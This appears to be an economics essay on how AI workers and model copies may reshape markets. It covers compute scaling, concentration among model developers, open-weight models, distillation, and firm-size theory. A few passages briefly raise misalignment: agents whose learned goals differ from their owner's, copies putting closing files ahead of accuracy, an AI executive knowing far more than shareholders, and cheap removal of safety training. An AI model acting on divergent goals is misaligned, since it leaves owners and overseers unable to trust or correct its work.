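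If every step of a project must be right, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. Raising per-step accuracy by less than a percentage point therefore lets a model handle projects ten times as long. An employer who needs short tasks done may hardly notice the difference, but it will matter a great deal to one who wants to hand over a month-long audit.

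Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when a richer company uses its extra inference compute to do more tasks, with the same amount of compute for each. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula covers this case. If c in the formula is 1, a developer that spends 100 times as much on training needs only a hundredth of the inference compute per task, as long as the tradeoff holds. Once more training stops reducing the inference compute a task needs, the developer that spent less can catch up. Invoice matching may reach that point long before auditing does.

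### How much does more training still buy?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the effect of training compute on scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Across all the models, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Among the major developers' models, it would raise that score to about 75% in the smaller half but only about 61% in the larger half. This fits the argument that returns diminish, although each half contained only 61 models.

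Compute still explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, so a developer without a lot of it was unlikely to lead. Catching up with an older standard took much less, because the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the period. The study excluded reasoning models, which use extra inference compute to work through a problem before answering, and relied on outside estimates of the training compute for some large proprietary models.

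Smaller developers can keep catching up only if they also benefit from technical progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small models trained with old and new methods. It finds that the most important advance, the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models, helped large training runs more than small ones. The paper estimates that between 2012 and 2023 algorithms became thousands of times more efficient for developers at the frontier, but less than 100 times for small training runs. The frontier figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments that used far less compute.

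Fogelson and colleagues reply that unequal progress of this kind is equivalent to faster growth in the leader's spending, which delays but does not prevent convergence on measures with an upper limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may instead have found methods that favor large runs because they were looking for ways to use ever more compute. If so, a slowdown in spending might lead them to look for methods that help smaller developers.

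How quickly a smaller developer could catch up is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Much of this may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. At the tenfold rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model in two years, even without cheaper chips. It would take about 14 months at the fastest rate in the range and more than six and a half years at the slowest. Catching up would take longer if the gains are smaller for small training runs.

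## Will a few companies own the best AI workers?

Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now receive most of the money that businesses pay for direct access to AI models. But the lead has changed hands, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why the model market could still end up with one or two suppliers. Its market data cover 2023 and 2024, but its reasoning can be tested against newer figures.

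### What a leading model requires

Korinek and Vipra count a high cost for training a model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to a particular use, such as tax work, and a low cost for running each copy. One trained model can serve accountants, programmers and hospitals, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries.

A newcomer also needs chips, data and skilled researchers, which are all scarce. Spending on compute for the leading models was roughly tripling each year when Korinek and Vipra wrote, and a few companies control the supply of compute. According to the OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market.

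Good public text is running out, and many websites now block the programs that collect it. This helps companies such as Google and Meta, which can train on material from their own services. Leading researchers prefer to work with plenty of compute and alongside other leading researchers, so a new company has to pay them extra to move.

A rich enough newcomer can overcome these obstacles. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, had one of the three top-rated models within 17 months.

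### Why competition makes training hard to pay for

Suppose two developers have each spent $1 billion on equally good models, and an hour of a copy's work costs either of them $5 in compute. Like the two competing suppliers of emulations, they will undercut each other until the price falls to $5, because they have already spent the $1 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market came close to it, with prices that barely covered running costs.

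A developer can recover its training cost if its model is better. Suppose its copies are worth $3 an hour more to customers than its rival's. It can then charge almost $8 while the rival charges $5. If customers buy 1 billion hours a year, the developer earns $250 million a month above its running costs and recovers the $1 billion in four months. If the rival catches up sooner, the developer loses money. If the next model costs $3 billion to train, the lead has to last a year, unless customers also buy more hours.

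The number of developers that can survive depends on how fast training costs grow relative to demand. Higher training costs push the market toward a single supplier, while growing demand makes room for more. Korinek and Vipra could not say which would grow faster. A shortage of chips weakens price competition, because a developer without spare chips cannot serve the customers that a lower price would attract.

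*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimates that AI brought in $1.70 of revenue this year for every dollar spent on developing models. That revenue must also pay for running copies of the models, so the industry may still be losing money.

The accounts Anthropic published before selling shares to the public show how narrow the margin can be even for a market leader. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) but made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Sacra, a research firm, calculates that revenue was 1.72 times the cost of compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08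 times a quarter earlier. This cost includes more than serving customers, so the ratio is not the markup on an hour of a copy's work.

Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $895.4 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time. If Anthropic had lost a tenth of its third-quarter revenue and its costs had stayed the same, its operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion.

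### Could the market tip?

Many online markets began with a crowd of loss-making competitors and ended with one or two dominant platforms. Economists call this tipping. Korinek and Vipra attribute it to economies of scale, network effects, data from users and habit. A network effect makes a service more valuable to each user as others join, as on a social network. AI models have weaker network effects, because an accountant gains little when other accountants use the same model. Customers' data can improve a model but are not the main source of progress. The data may help a smaller rival more if the leader already has so much that it learns little from the next customer.

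Unlike earlier platforms, an AI developer can also put copies of its best model to work on the next one, which may widen its lead. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and expect it to be powerful unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes this loop as Anthropic's core business plan and reads the filing as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Several developers can run such a loop at once, so the market would tip only if one moved faster than the rest.

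Mergers could also concentrate the market. A developer that merges with a chip maker or cloud company secures its supply of compute, and the merged company can refuse to serve other developers or charge them more. A developer that merges with a maker of office software gains access to millions of users, and its rivals may lose that access. Such mergers can also benefit customers. If a model owner and a software company each add a markup, the final price includes both, and a merged company may find it profitable to charge less.

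### Gans on data

In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, looks to data for the source of lasting market power. He distinguishes the markets for training data, input data and predictions.

Training data mainly affects which companies can enter the market. A company can sell its data and still use it, but it may refuse because the buyer could build a better model and displace the seller. Input data is the facts a model needs for a particular job, such as a client's latest invoices. In slides for a 2024 talk, Gans notes that sharing input data changes how hard companies compete but not how many there are. Companies sometimes share this data voluntarily, but less often when they have more market power.

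Gans's main example of a market for predictions is advertising, where a platform predicts which viewers will want a product. Better predictions do not always raise the platform's profit, because an advertiser who can find the right viewers needs fewer ads. In a model he developed with the economist Susan Athey, the platform gains only if its advertising space is limited.

Gans concludes that market power is more likely to fade if companies can trade data, because a newcomer can then buy the data it lacks. For AI labor, this gives customers some bargaining power, because the owner of the best model may still need an accounting firm's records to do the firm's work well.

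### Market shares in 2026

Menlo Ventures estimates how much businesses spend on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send work directly to a model. Menlo's report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). The table gives the shares and the concentration index they imply if many small suppliers make up the rest.

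| Supplier | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 31 |
| Google | 21 | 9 |
| All others | 12 | 5 |
| **Herfindahl-Hirschman index** | **2,770** | **4,067** |

The index was already far above 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, and it rose by nearly half in a year.

Other measures put a different company in front. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey of 162 businesses, in which 33% named OpenAI as their main platform for building AI agents, 24% named Google and 11% named Anthropic. Data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, show Anthropic passing OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026). Ramp's data showed OpenAI regaining ground by August, according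 to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026).

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft. The market has stayed concentrated since then, but its leader has changed, which suggests that the leader's position is less secure than its share implies.

The OECD finds much more competition when it counts developers instead of sales. It counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also tracks which developers offer the best model at one or more price levels. That group grew from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays in it for only a few months.

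Many companies can build a good model, but few earn much from one. Anthropic earned the most revenue in July 2026 although its tokens cost more than its competitors', according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. This suggests that the models aren't close substitutes, since the cheapest would otherwise win the most business. One likely reason is that a slightly lower error rate lets a model complete much longer projects, so customers with demanding work will pay extra for the best model.

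### Open-weight models

Any company with enough chips can run an open-weight model and compete on price, so even a dominant developer of such models has little power over what a copy costs.

How much this limits the leaders depends on how far behind the open-weight models are. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. In the example with a $3 advantage, four months is just enough time for the leader to recover its training costs.

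Open models lag further behind in some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity, and the UK government's AI security institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot easily prepare a model for private tests, so the longer figure may better reflect the lag on unfamiliar work.

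Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

Open-weight models already do a substantial part of AI work. 岳 reports that their share of the tokens used by US businesses rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. They cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. These averages cover models of different quality, so the price gap between equally good models may be smaller.

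Chinese developers receive 89% of the money that US businesses spend on open-weight models, and one of them, Moonshot, receives 61%. The supply of these models depends on such companies continuing to pay for training and give the results away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, so a free model did not undercut its sales, and because its early models were too weak to compete with the leaders' paid ones. A developer that catches up, or that needs to recover much higher training costs, may stop publishing its best models.

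### Distillation, prices and switching

A developer can also learn from a rival's stronger model through distillation, in which it rents copies of that model, gives them many tasks, and trains its own model on the answers. If the developer buys a million worked tax problems for $1 each, it spends $1 million to acquire some of the skill that the leader spent $1 billion to create. It still needs a reasonably good model to start from, and it can copy only what the leader has already released.

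OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but requests made for that purpose can look like ordinary work. In Gans's terms, a model owner sells training data whenever it sells a copy's work. The owner can refuse to sell its original data but must still give paying customers the answers.

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models also fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Lower prices make AI labor available to many more firms, but they are weak evidence about market power because the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen too. The price of a finished job may have fallen less, since AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

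Customers who use several suppliers can switch easily. Of the 45 businesses in Marshall's survey that used Anthropic's agent platform, 28 did not use it as their main platform. Services such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through one connection. Switching is harder once a customer has built a product into its daily work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that a lead on tests loses half its value in 6 to 12 months but that switching costs last. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which customers have built into their systems for testing software and complying with regulations.

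### Would an owner keep its best copies?

The company that owns the best AI model would have to keep the best copies for itself, or give its own business better terms than competitors get, to dominate accounting, law or software development through that model.

Keeping the best AI workers to itself is often less profitable for a company than it sounds. Suppose an hour of tax work by the best copies is worth $10 more to an accounting firm than an hour by the next-best copies, which anyone can rent for $5. The owner of the best model can charge almost $15 an hour. If running the model also costs $5 an hour and accounting firms rent 100 million hours a year, the owner earns about $1 billion a year.

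Suppose the company keeps the copies and opens its own accounting firm. It has the same $10 advantage over firms that rent the next-best copies, so it can earn $1 billion only by winning all the work. With a tenth of the work, it would earn $100 million and would also have to pay for offices, licenses and people who take responsibility for the results. Antitrust economists use similar reasoning to argue that a supplier with market power often gains little by taking over its customers' industry.

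A short lead makes it even less attractive for a company to keep its AI copies instead of renting them out. Clients may take years to trust a new accounting firm, while a rival could have an equally good model within months. Meanwhile, the rival would collect the rental income and could spend it on training.

The argument for renting depends on the owner being able to charge what its copies are worth. Developers usually charge by the token, so an hour of copying invoices might cost the customer the same as an hour spent finding a valuable drug. If the owner cannot tell these uses apart, or cannot charge more for the valuable one, it may prefer to search for the drug itself. Renting also exposes the model to distillation, in which others train their own model on its outputs. And when chips are scarce, every copy the owner rents out leaves fewer chips for its own work.

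AI research is probably the strongest reason for an owner to keep copies for itself. If copies speed up work on the next model, they extend the owner's lead in every industry, and renting them to other developers would help those developers catch up. An owner might therefore reserve its newest copies for research and rent slightly older ones to everyone else.

Owners can also compete with the firms that rent copies from them, as has already happened in coding. Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of the AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Other companies' sales of AI coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. These figures imply that the developers' share of the market rose from about 22% to 71%. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies split 70% of the market, so they account for nearly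 all of the developers' share. The developers overtook the other companies without shutting them out, since those companies could still rent models and grow.

AI companies have restricted access to their models. OpenAI gave a few businesses, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4 and therefore a head start on their competitors. Meta's license for Llama excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which Korinek and Vipra interpret as a way to keep rival social networks from benefiting from Llama.

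In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The company cited a leap in the model's ability to hack software. In June the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards. A restriction that ended within about two months fits the stated security reason better than a plan to take over customers' industries. Whatever the motive, the restriction gave the chosen organizations an advantage. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favor large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance.

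None of these owners kept its best copies to take over its customers' industry. But developers do not have to announce models they use only internally, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that this does not happen.

### Remedies and their costs

Korinek and Vipra suggest public datasets and, in some cases, compulsory data sharing. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can prevent this. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* objects that developers can already buy training data or get it for free, so regulators would be solving a problem that does not exist. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that regulators who examine one market at a time miss the harm, because a company can use data from search or advertising to strengthen its position in AI.

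Common technical standards would make it easier to change suppliers. Korinek and Vipra favor making systems work together, as does the OECD. Standards would help less when a customer has spent months adapting its procedures to one company's product.

Competition authorities could also examine partnerships that fall short of a merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the AI company Inflection's staff and paid $650 million for a license, without buying the company. Korinek and Vipra favor stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance, because a company can absorb a rival's secrets before a court undoes the deal. But blocking too many partnerships could reduce competition if young developers have no other way to pay for chips. In INET's *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek proposes public funding for computing, which would make such developers less dependent on large partners.

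A rule of equal access would limit an owner's choice between renting out copies and keeping them. Korinek and Vipra compare AI models to electricity, which US utilities must sell to similar customers on similar terms. Applied strictly, such a rule would have required Anthropic to offer Mythos Preview to everyone or to no one. Regulators could allow exceptions for security, but an owner might then use security as an excuse to refuse competitors. Regulators would also have to decide what price counts as access. If they kept it close to running costs, developers could not recover their training costs.

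Korinek and Vipra also consider requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their most intelligent tools. This would weaken the intelligence feedback loop, but it would also reduce the reward for discoveries and could spread dangerous abilities. Support for open-weight models could also spread dangerous abilities, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. Korinek said in a 2024 talk, summarized in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, that anyone could remove the safety training from Meta's Llama for less than $1 million. Competition may also lead developers to neglect safety, so Korinek and Vipra accept that governments might have to give up some competition if AI becomes dangerous enough.

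Timing is also a problem. The OECD warns that intervening early can hamper innovation, while intervening late may mean a few companies are already entrenched. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company must meet the size criteria for three years before regulators can designate it a "gatekeeper" with special obligations. Three years ago, OpenAI's models accounted for more than two thirds of all spending on generative AI, and Anthropic was too small to have its own entry in the market data.

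## What keeps firms from growing without limit, and would copies remove it?

An accounting firm could outgrow all its rivals without owning the best model, even if they all rented copies on the same terms, if nothing made a larger firm harder to run. Hadfield and Koh quote the economist Frank Knight, who observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Yet no firm produces everything, and most of the explanations economists have offered depend on the limits of human managers and workers. A firm staffed by copies might escape those limits.

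### The cost of using markets

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if markets work so well. His answer was that markets are costly to use. A buyer has to compare prices, negotiate terms, write a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it. An employer can assign the work instead, but then has to manage it. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) states Coase's rule that a firm's boundary lies where the marginal cost of organizing work internally equals the marginal cost of using the market.

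Suppose an accounting firm can handle a foreign country's taxes in-house or pay a local specialist, and the work itself costs the same either way. Finding and supervising a specialist costs $60,000 a year. Managing the work in-house costs $40,000 for the firm's fifth country but $80,000 for its twentieth, because its managers are already busy. The firm will bring more countries in-house until managing one more would cost $60,000.

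Copies could lower both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of buying it on the market. They could manage a firm's work in its twentieth country, but they could also find an outside specialist and draft the contract. Coase's rule therefore does not determine whether firms would grow.

Trading with another firm also carries a risk that contracts cannot fully remove. If a supplier builds software that only one client can use, that client can demand a lower price afterward. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) recounts how Oliver Williamson and later economists treated such risks as a reason to combine the two businesses. Copies might reduce the potential losses by making the software cheap to rebuild, but they could not foresee every dispute when drafting the contract.

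### Attention, incentives and know-how

Managers have limited attention, so a larger firm needs more layers of them. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, describe a 1967 model by Williamson in which a firm loses some control at each layer. If each manager supervises ten people and 90% of an instruction's intent survives each step down, 73% reaches the bottom of a firm with 1,000 front-line workers, but only 53% reaches the bottom of a firm with a million. If AI let each manager supervise 100 people and preserved 99% of the intent at each step, the larger firm would need three steps instead of six, and 97% would get through.

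Copies would ease this limit but not remove it. A firm could run as many copies of its best manager as it needed, all with the same judgment, but each would learn different facts from its work. A copy that had spent the morning on a client's accounts would have to tell the others what it found. If each of 1,000 copies writes a 1,000-token report for all the others, together they must read about a billion tokens. With 10,000 copies, the total is about 100 billion. Summaries would reduce the reading but leave things out, as reports from human managers do.

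A second difficulty is that employees and owners want different things. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, while developers might design AI agents with no inclination to shirk. That could save a firm much of what it spends on monitoring and bonuses. But Hadfield and Koh also warn that developers cannot be sure what goals an agent has acquired in training. Copies of one model may agree with each other more than human colleagues do and still have different goals from the owner's. If they all prioritize closing a file over getting it right, a firm gains little by having one copy check another.

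Copying removes the shortage of know-how more completely than any other limit on growth, because a new copy has every skill in the model's parameters. To give that copy what others have learned on the job, the firm must record those lessons and pass them on, or retrain the model. Some of a firm's other advantages, such as a license or a client's trust, are not in the parameters.

### A firm that can copy itself

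The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company without human staff in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu. It assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. Patel is only 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

In Patel's example, Google makes a million copies of AI workers as good as its best engineers. It can also copy a whole team whose members work well together and assign each new team a different project. Copies of an AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers, so the same mind can plan products, review code and answer customers. A central version of the executive learns from what all the copies see and sends out new, specialized copies. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computation for this central executive, because a single good decision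 could be worth billions.

Patel expects almost no miscommunication in such a firm, because models could exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing to each other. In a footnote, though, he suggests that firms might want to keep messages short and discrete, since compressing information helps turn it into insight. Doing so would bring back some of the information loss that direct exchange avoids. He also says that managers and staff would no longer have conflicting aims, but expects a worse conflict between the AI executive, who would know almost everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know no more than they do today.

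The essay borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen about why the best companies do not take over the economy. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen explains that evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and the market selects among them by driving some into bankruptcy, but they cannot replicate themselves. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point earlier in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, where he noted that much of a company's character comes from its top executives, who cannot be copied.

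A firm staffed by copies could come much closer to replication. If one of its hundred branches found a better way to audit clients, headquarters could replace the staff of the other 99 with copies of that branch's staff, along with their instructions and records. A human firm would have to retrain everyone, and the method might not survive the retraining.

However, copies of a successful firm could have different owners. The founder could license them to a hundred independent businesses, much as a restaurant chain sells franchises. Patel expects industry-specific data and other intellectual property to become a firm's main protection once talent is easy to copy. The best firm might then spread as one company or as many, depending partly on whether it earns more by using that property itself or by licensing it.

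### Scale, scope and new markets

Hadfield and Koh distinguish three ways AI agents could enlarge a firm. The firm could sell more of what it already makes, enter other existing industries, or create new ones.

Data could make growth within an industry self-reinforcing. As agents work, they produce records that the firm can use to train them further, and every copy gets the improvement. An accounting firm that processes 10 million invoices will see a one-in-a-million error about ten times, while a firm with a tenth of the business may see it once. Hadfield and Koh contrast this use of data with prediction, such as forecasting demand, where extra data brings diminishing returns. Whether training agents on their work records avoids diminishing returns is an empirical question. A firm that rents its copies also needs the right to train on the records and a model it can adapt.

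Firms can expand into other industries more easily if skills learned in one field carry over to another, or if AI makes a varied business cheaper to coordinate. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which firms can merge or split up their capabilities. In this model, as the cost of keeping different capabilities in one firm falls, the economy can shift suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that each operate in many industries.

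Such firms could be enormous without making any single market concentrated. If twenty conglomerates each held 5% of every industry, they would own the whole economy, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in each industry would be only 500.

AI agents could also speed up research and lead to new kinds of products. A firm that invents a product starts with the entire market for it, although competitors with similar agents might soon develop substitutes.

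### Hayek's local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason why one organization cannot run everything. In 1945 he argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it lies with people in particular places, such as a shipper who knows of a half-empty truck. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens when machines can record that knowledge and process it centrally.

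In their model, a headquarters and two café managers each decide how much effort to put into the business, for example by learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so each side's incentive depends on how much of the gain it can bargain for, and that depends on who owns the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters coordinates both cafés. Let α be the fraction of her effort's value that she could keep if she owned her café and ran it alone. Leaving out a part that is the same in both cases, her reward for extra effort is proportional to

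λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do.

Central ownership therefore gives the manager a stronger incentive if λ > 1 + 3α. It always strengthens the incentive at headquarters, so under this condition it also creates more value in total. If the manager could keep half the value alone (α = 1/2), coordination would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable (λ > 2.5).

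If only the manager can know the neighborhood, headquarters cannot use her café without her, and owning both cafés gives it no extra bargaining power over either manager. Local ownership is then always better in the model, as Hayek's argument implies. But if sales records and AI can capture what she knows, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café, and the condition above applies.

Headquarters must also be able to process the information. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate K, central ownership is better if

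λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can coordinate only 20 of them, λ must exceed about 6, but if it can coordinate all 100, λ has to exceed only about 1.2. Copies matter here because a firm can have them read the records, using as many as it can afford.

Retailers began to centralize decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers later decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this history as consistent with their theory, but large chains also gained from buying in bulk and opening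 stores in more places, so the trend alone doesn't show how much centralized knowledge contributed.

They also list reasons why some decisions would stay local. People may handle rare cases better than a system trained on common ones. Some decisions cannot wait for a distant computer, and the law may require a person to make others. And if headquarters' expertise also becomes easy to record and transfer, an independent café owner can use it too.

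### The case for smaller or looser firms

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that most of the cost of using a market is human time. An AI agent could ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once, negotiate with many of them for months, and then monitor the winner's work. A small accounting firm could use such agents to assemble a team of specialists for each client, where today it would need a permanent staff. Shahidi and colleagues expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. Some of the savings may disappear, however, because suppliers may flood buyers with bids that cost almost nothing to send, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare.

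Klein and Wieczorek argue more directly for smaller firms. Connecting each of 50 software services separately to all the others requires 1,225 connections, but only 50 if they all use a common standard. A firm could then buy each service from a different specialist without creating an unmanageable amount of technical work.

Large firms also have to keep their internal systems up to date. When a tax rule changes, the firm may have to revise its software and test it against many older systems that depend on it. Klein and Wieczorek argue that the cost of these updates grows faster than the firm. An outside specialist can spread the cost of compliance over many customers, while a firm that does the work itself pays all of it.

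Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to favor larger firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, and smaller ones where it changes quickly, as in law, medicine and software. This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it against long-run data on firm sizes. The two also founded a company that builds infrastructure for such businesses. AI copies could update a large firm's old systems as well as a specialist's new ones, which would weaken the argument in the fields where they expect firms to shrink.

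Even if they are right, the economy would still have a few huge companies, which they predict would coordinate the work of the many specialists around them. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Going Headless?* that open technical standards would not prevent this, because the company whose AI agent receives a customer's request can decide which specialist gets the job or develop a competing service. Specialists are better protected if customers need someone to answer for the result, such as a licensed accountant who signs the accounts and keeps the evidence behind them.

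The most general argument against a single giant firm is that it would lose an outside test of its decisions. Branwen compares a company's internal plans to a fast learner that may be pursuing the wrong goal. Profit and loss act as a check on that learner, because a company that keeps wasting money eventually fails. The check is slow, since a large company such as Sears can take decades to fail, and crude, since bankruptcy does not reveal which of a million decisions was to blame. But a firm that produced everything could not even use rivals' prices to find out that its accounting department cost too much. Patel accepts this argument and expects very large firms, but not necessarily one that takes over the economy.

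A firm can learn that it has misjudged its customers when they leave for a competitor, but a single giant firm would lack this test. Copies of AI workers would not replace it, because a million copies can plan in great detail and still share a mistaken idea of what customers want. The firm could imitate the test by making its departments compete for computing power, but it would still have to choose how to score them. This argument against unlimited growth is much weaker for five giant firms than for one, since five could still lose customers to each other.

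### Lower costs inside firms or between them?

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on which costs fall. A company that needs legal work can hire outside lawyers at a price p per hour, or pay a fixed cost F each year to maintain its own legal team, plus c for each hour of work. The in-house team is cheaper if the company needs more than F/(p − c) hours a year. The table applies this formula to invented figures.

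| Situation | Fixed cost of own team | Own cost per hour | Outside price per hour | Hours needed to justify own team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | $200 | $500 | 1,000 |
| AI lowers only internal costs | $150,000 | $100 | $500 | 375 |
| AI also lowers the outside price | $150,000 | $100 | $200 | 1,500 |

A company that needs 800 hours of legal work a year would hire outside lawyers before AI, bring the work in-house in the second case, and go back to outside lawyers in the third.

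US data show no clear movement in either direction so far. In 2024, 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal-services industry, compared with 28.7% in 2019. This is weak evidence about where the work is going, because a company's existing lawyers could use AI to do more of it without the company hiring anyone. The data also predate the most capable AI agents, and even in October 2026 the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks on one demanding legal test. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which produces such tests, but their employment figures do not depend on the tests.

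Copies would favor larger firms if the copies worked together much better under one owner than under contracts between firms. Within a firm, they can share client files and warn each other about mistakes, while copies working for competitors may have to keep this information secret. Copies would favor smaller firms if buyers could cheaply verify a supplier's work, because buyers could then benefit from competition among suppliers without managing the work themselves. Greater skill at the work need not favor either, because a copy that is better at tax law can be as useful to a specialist firm as to a large one. In the model from Imas and colleagues, with the mix of people and AI held fixed, firms prefer to be larger only when their workers coordinate better. Researchers have begun to test how well teams of AI agents coordinate.

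## When could one firm of copies take over a market?

If every copy a firm added made the others more productive, the largest firm would have the lowest costs, and only a shortage of customers would stop it from growing. Imas and colleagues work out how well copies would have to coordinate for this to happen, and how human pay would change in the process. All three are affiliated with Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells AI models. They describe their results as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts.

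The theory distinguishes between competence and coordination. Competence is how well an agent does its tasks, and greater competence raises output by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is how well an agent works with others, and it determines whether output per worker rises or falls as the firm grows.

### Fourteen workers

The main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and the writers' scores are the reverse. The coordinators score only 1 at both, but their coordination score is 0.97, while everyone else's is 0.75. A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its average scores:

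L = 2/(1/coding + 1/writing).

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5, which none of its members could reach alone.

In a firm of m workers whose average coordination is k, output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1).

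The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly with the first few workers and never exceeds 5.75. The last term combines the benefit workers get from building on their colleagues' output with the drawback of splitting their attention among those colleagues. If k is below 1, the drawback is larger and the term shrinks as the firm grows. Imas and colleagues concede that this exact formula is somewhat arbitrary, but their general results need only weaker assumptions about its shape.

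A firm's best size is the one at which output per worker peaks. Setting the derivative of the formula's logarithm to zero gives

1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − k)/(1 + m), so m = 1.75/(1 − k) − 1.

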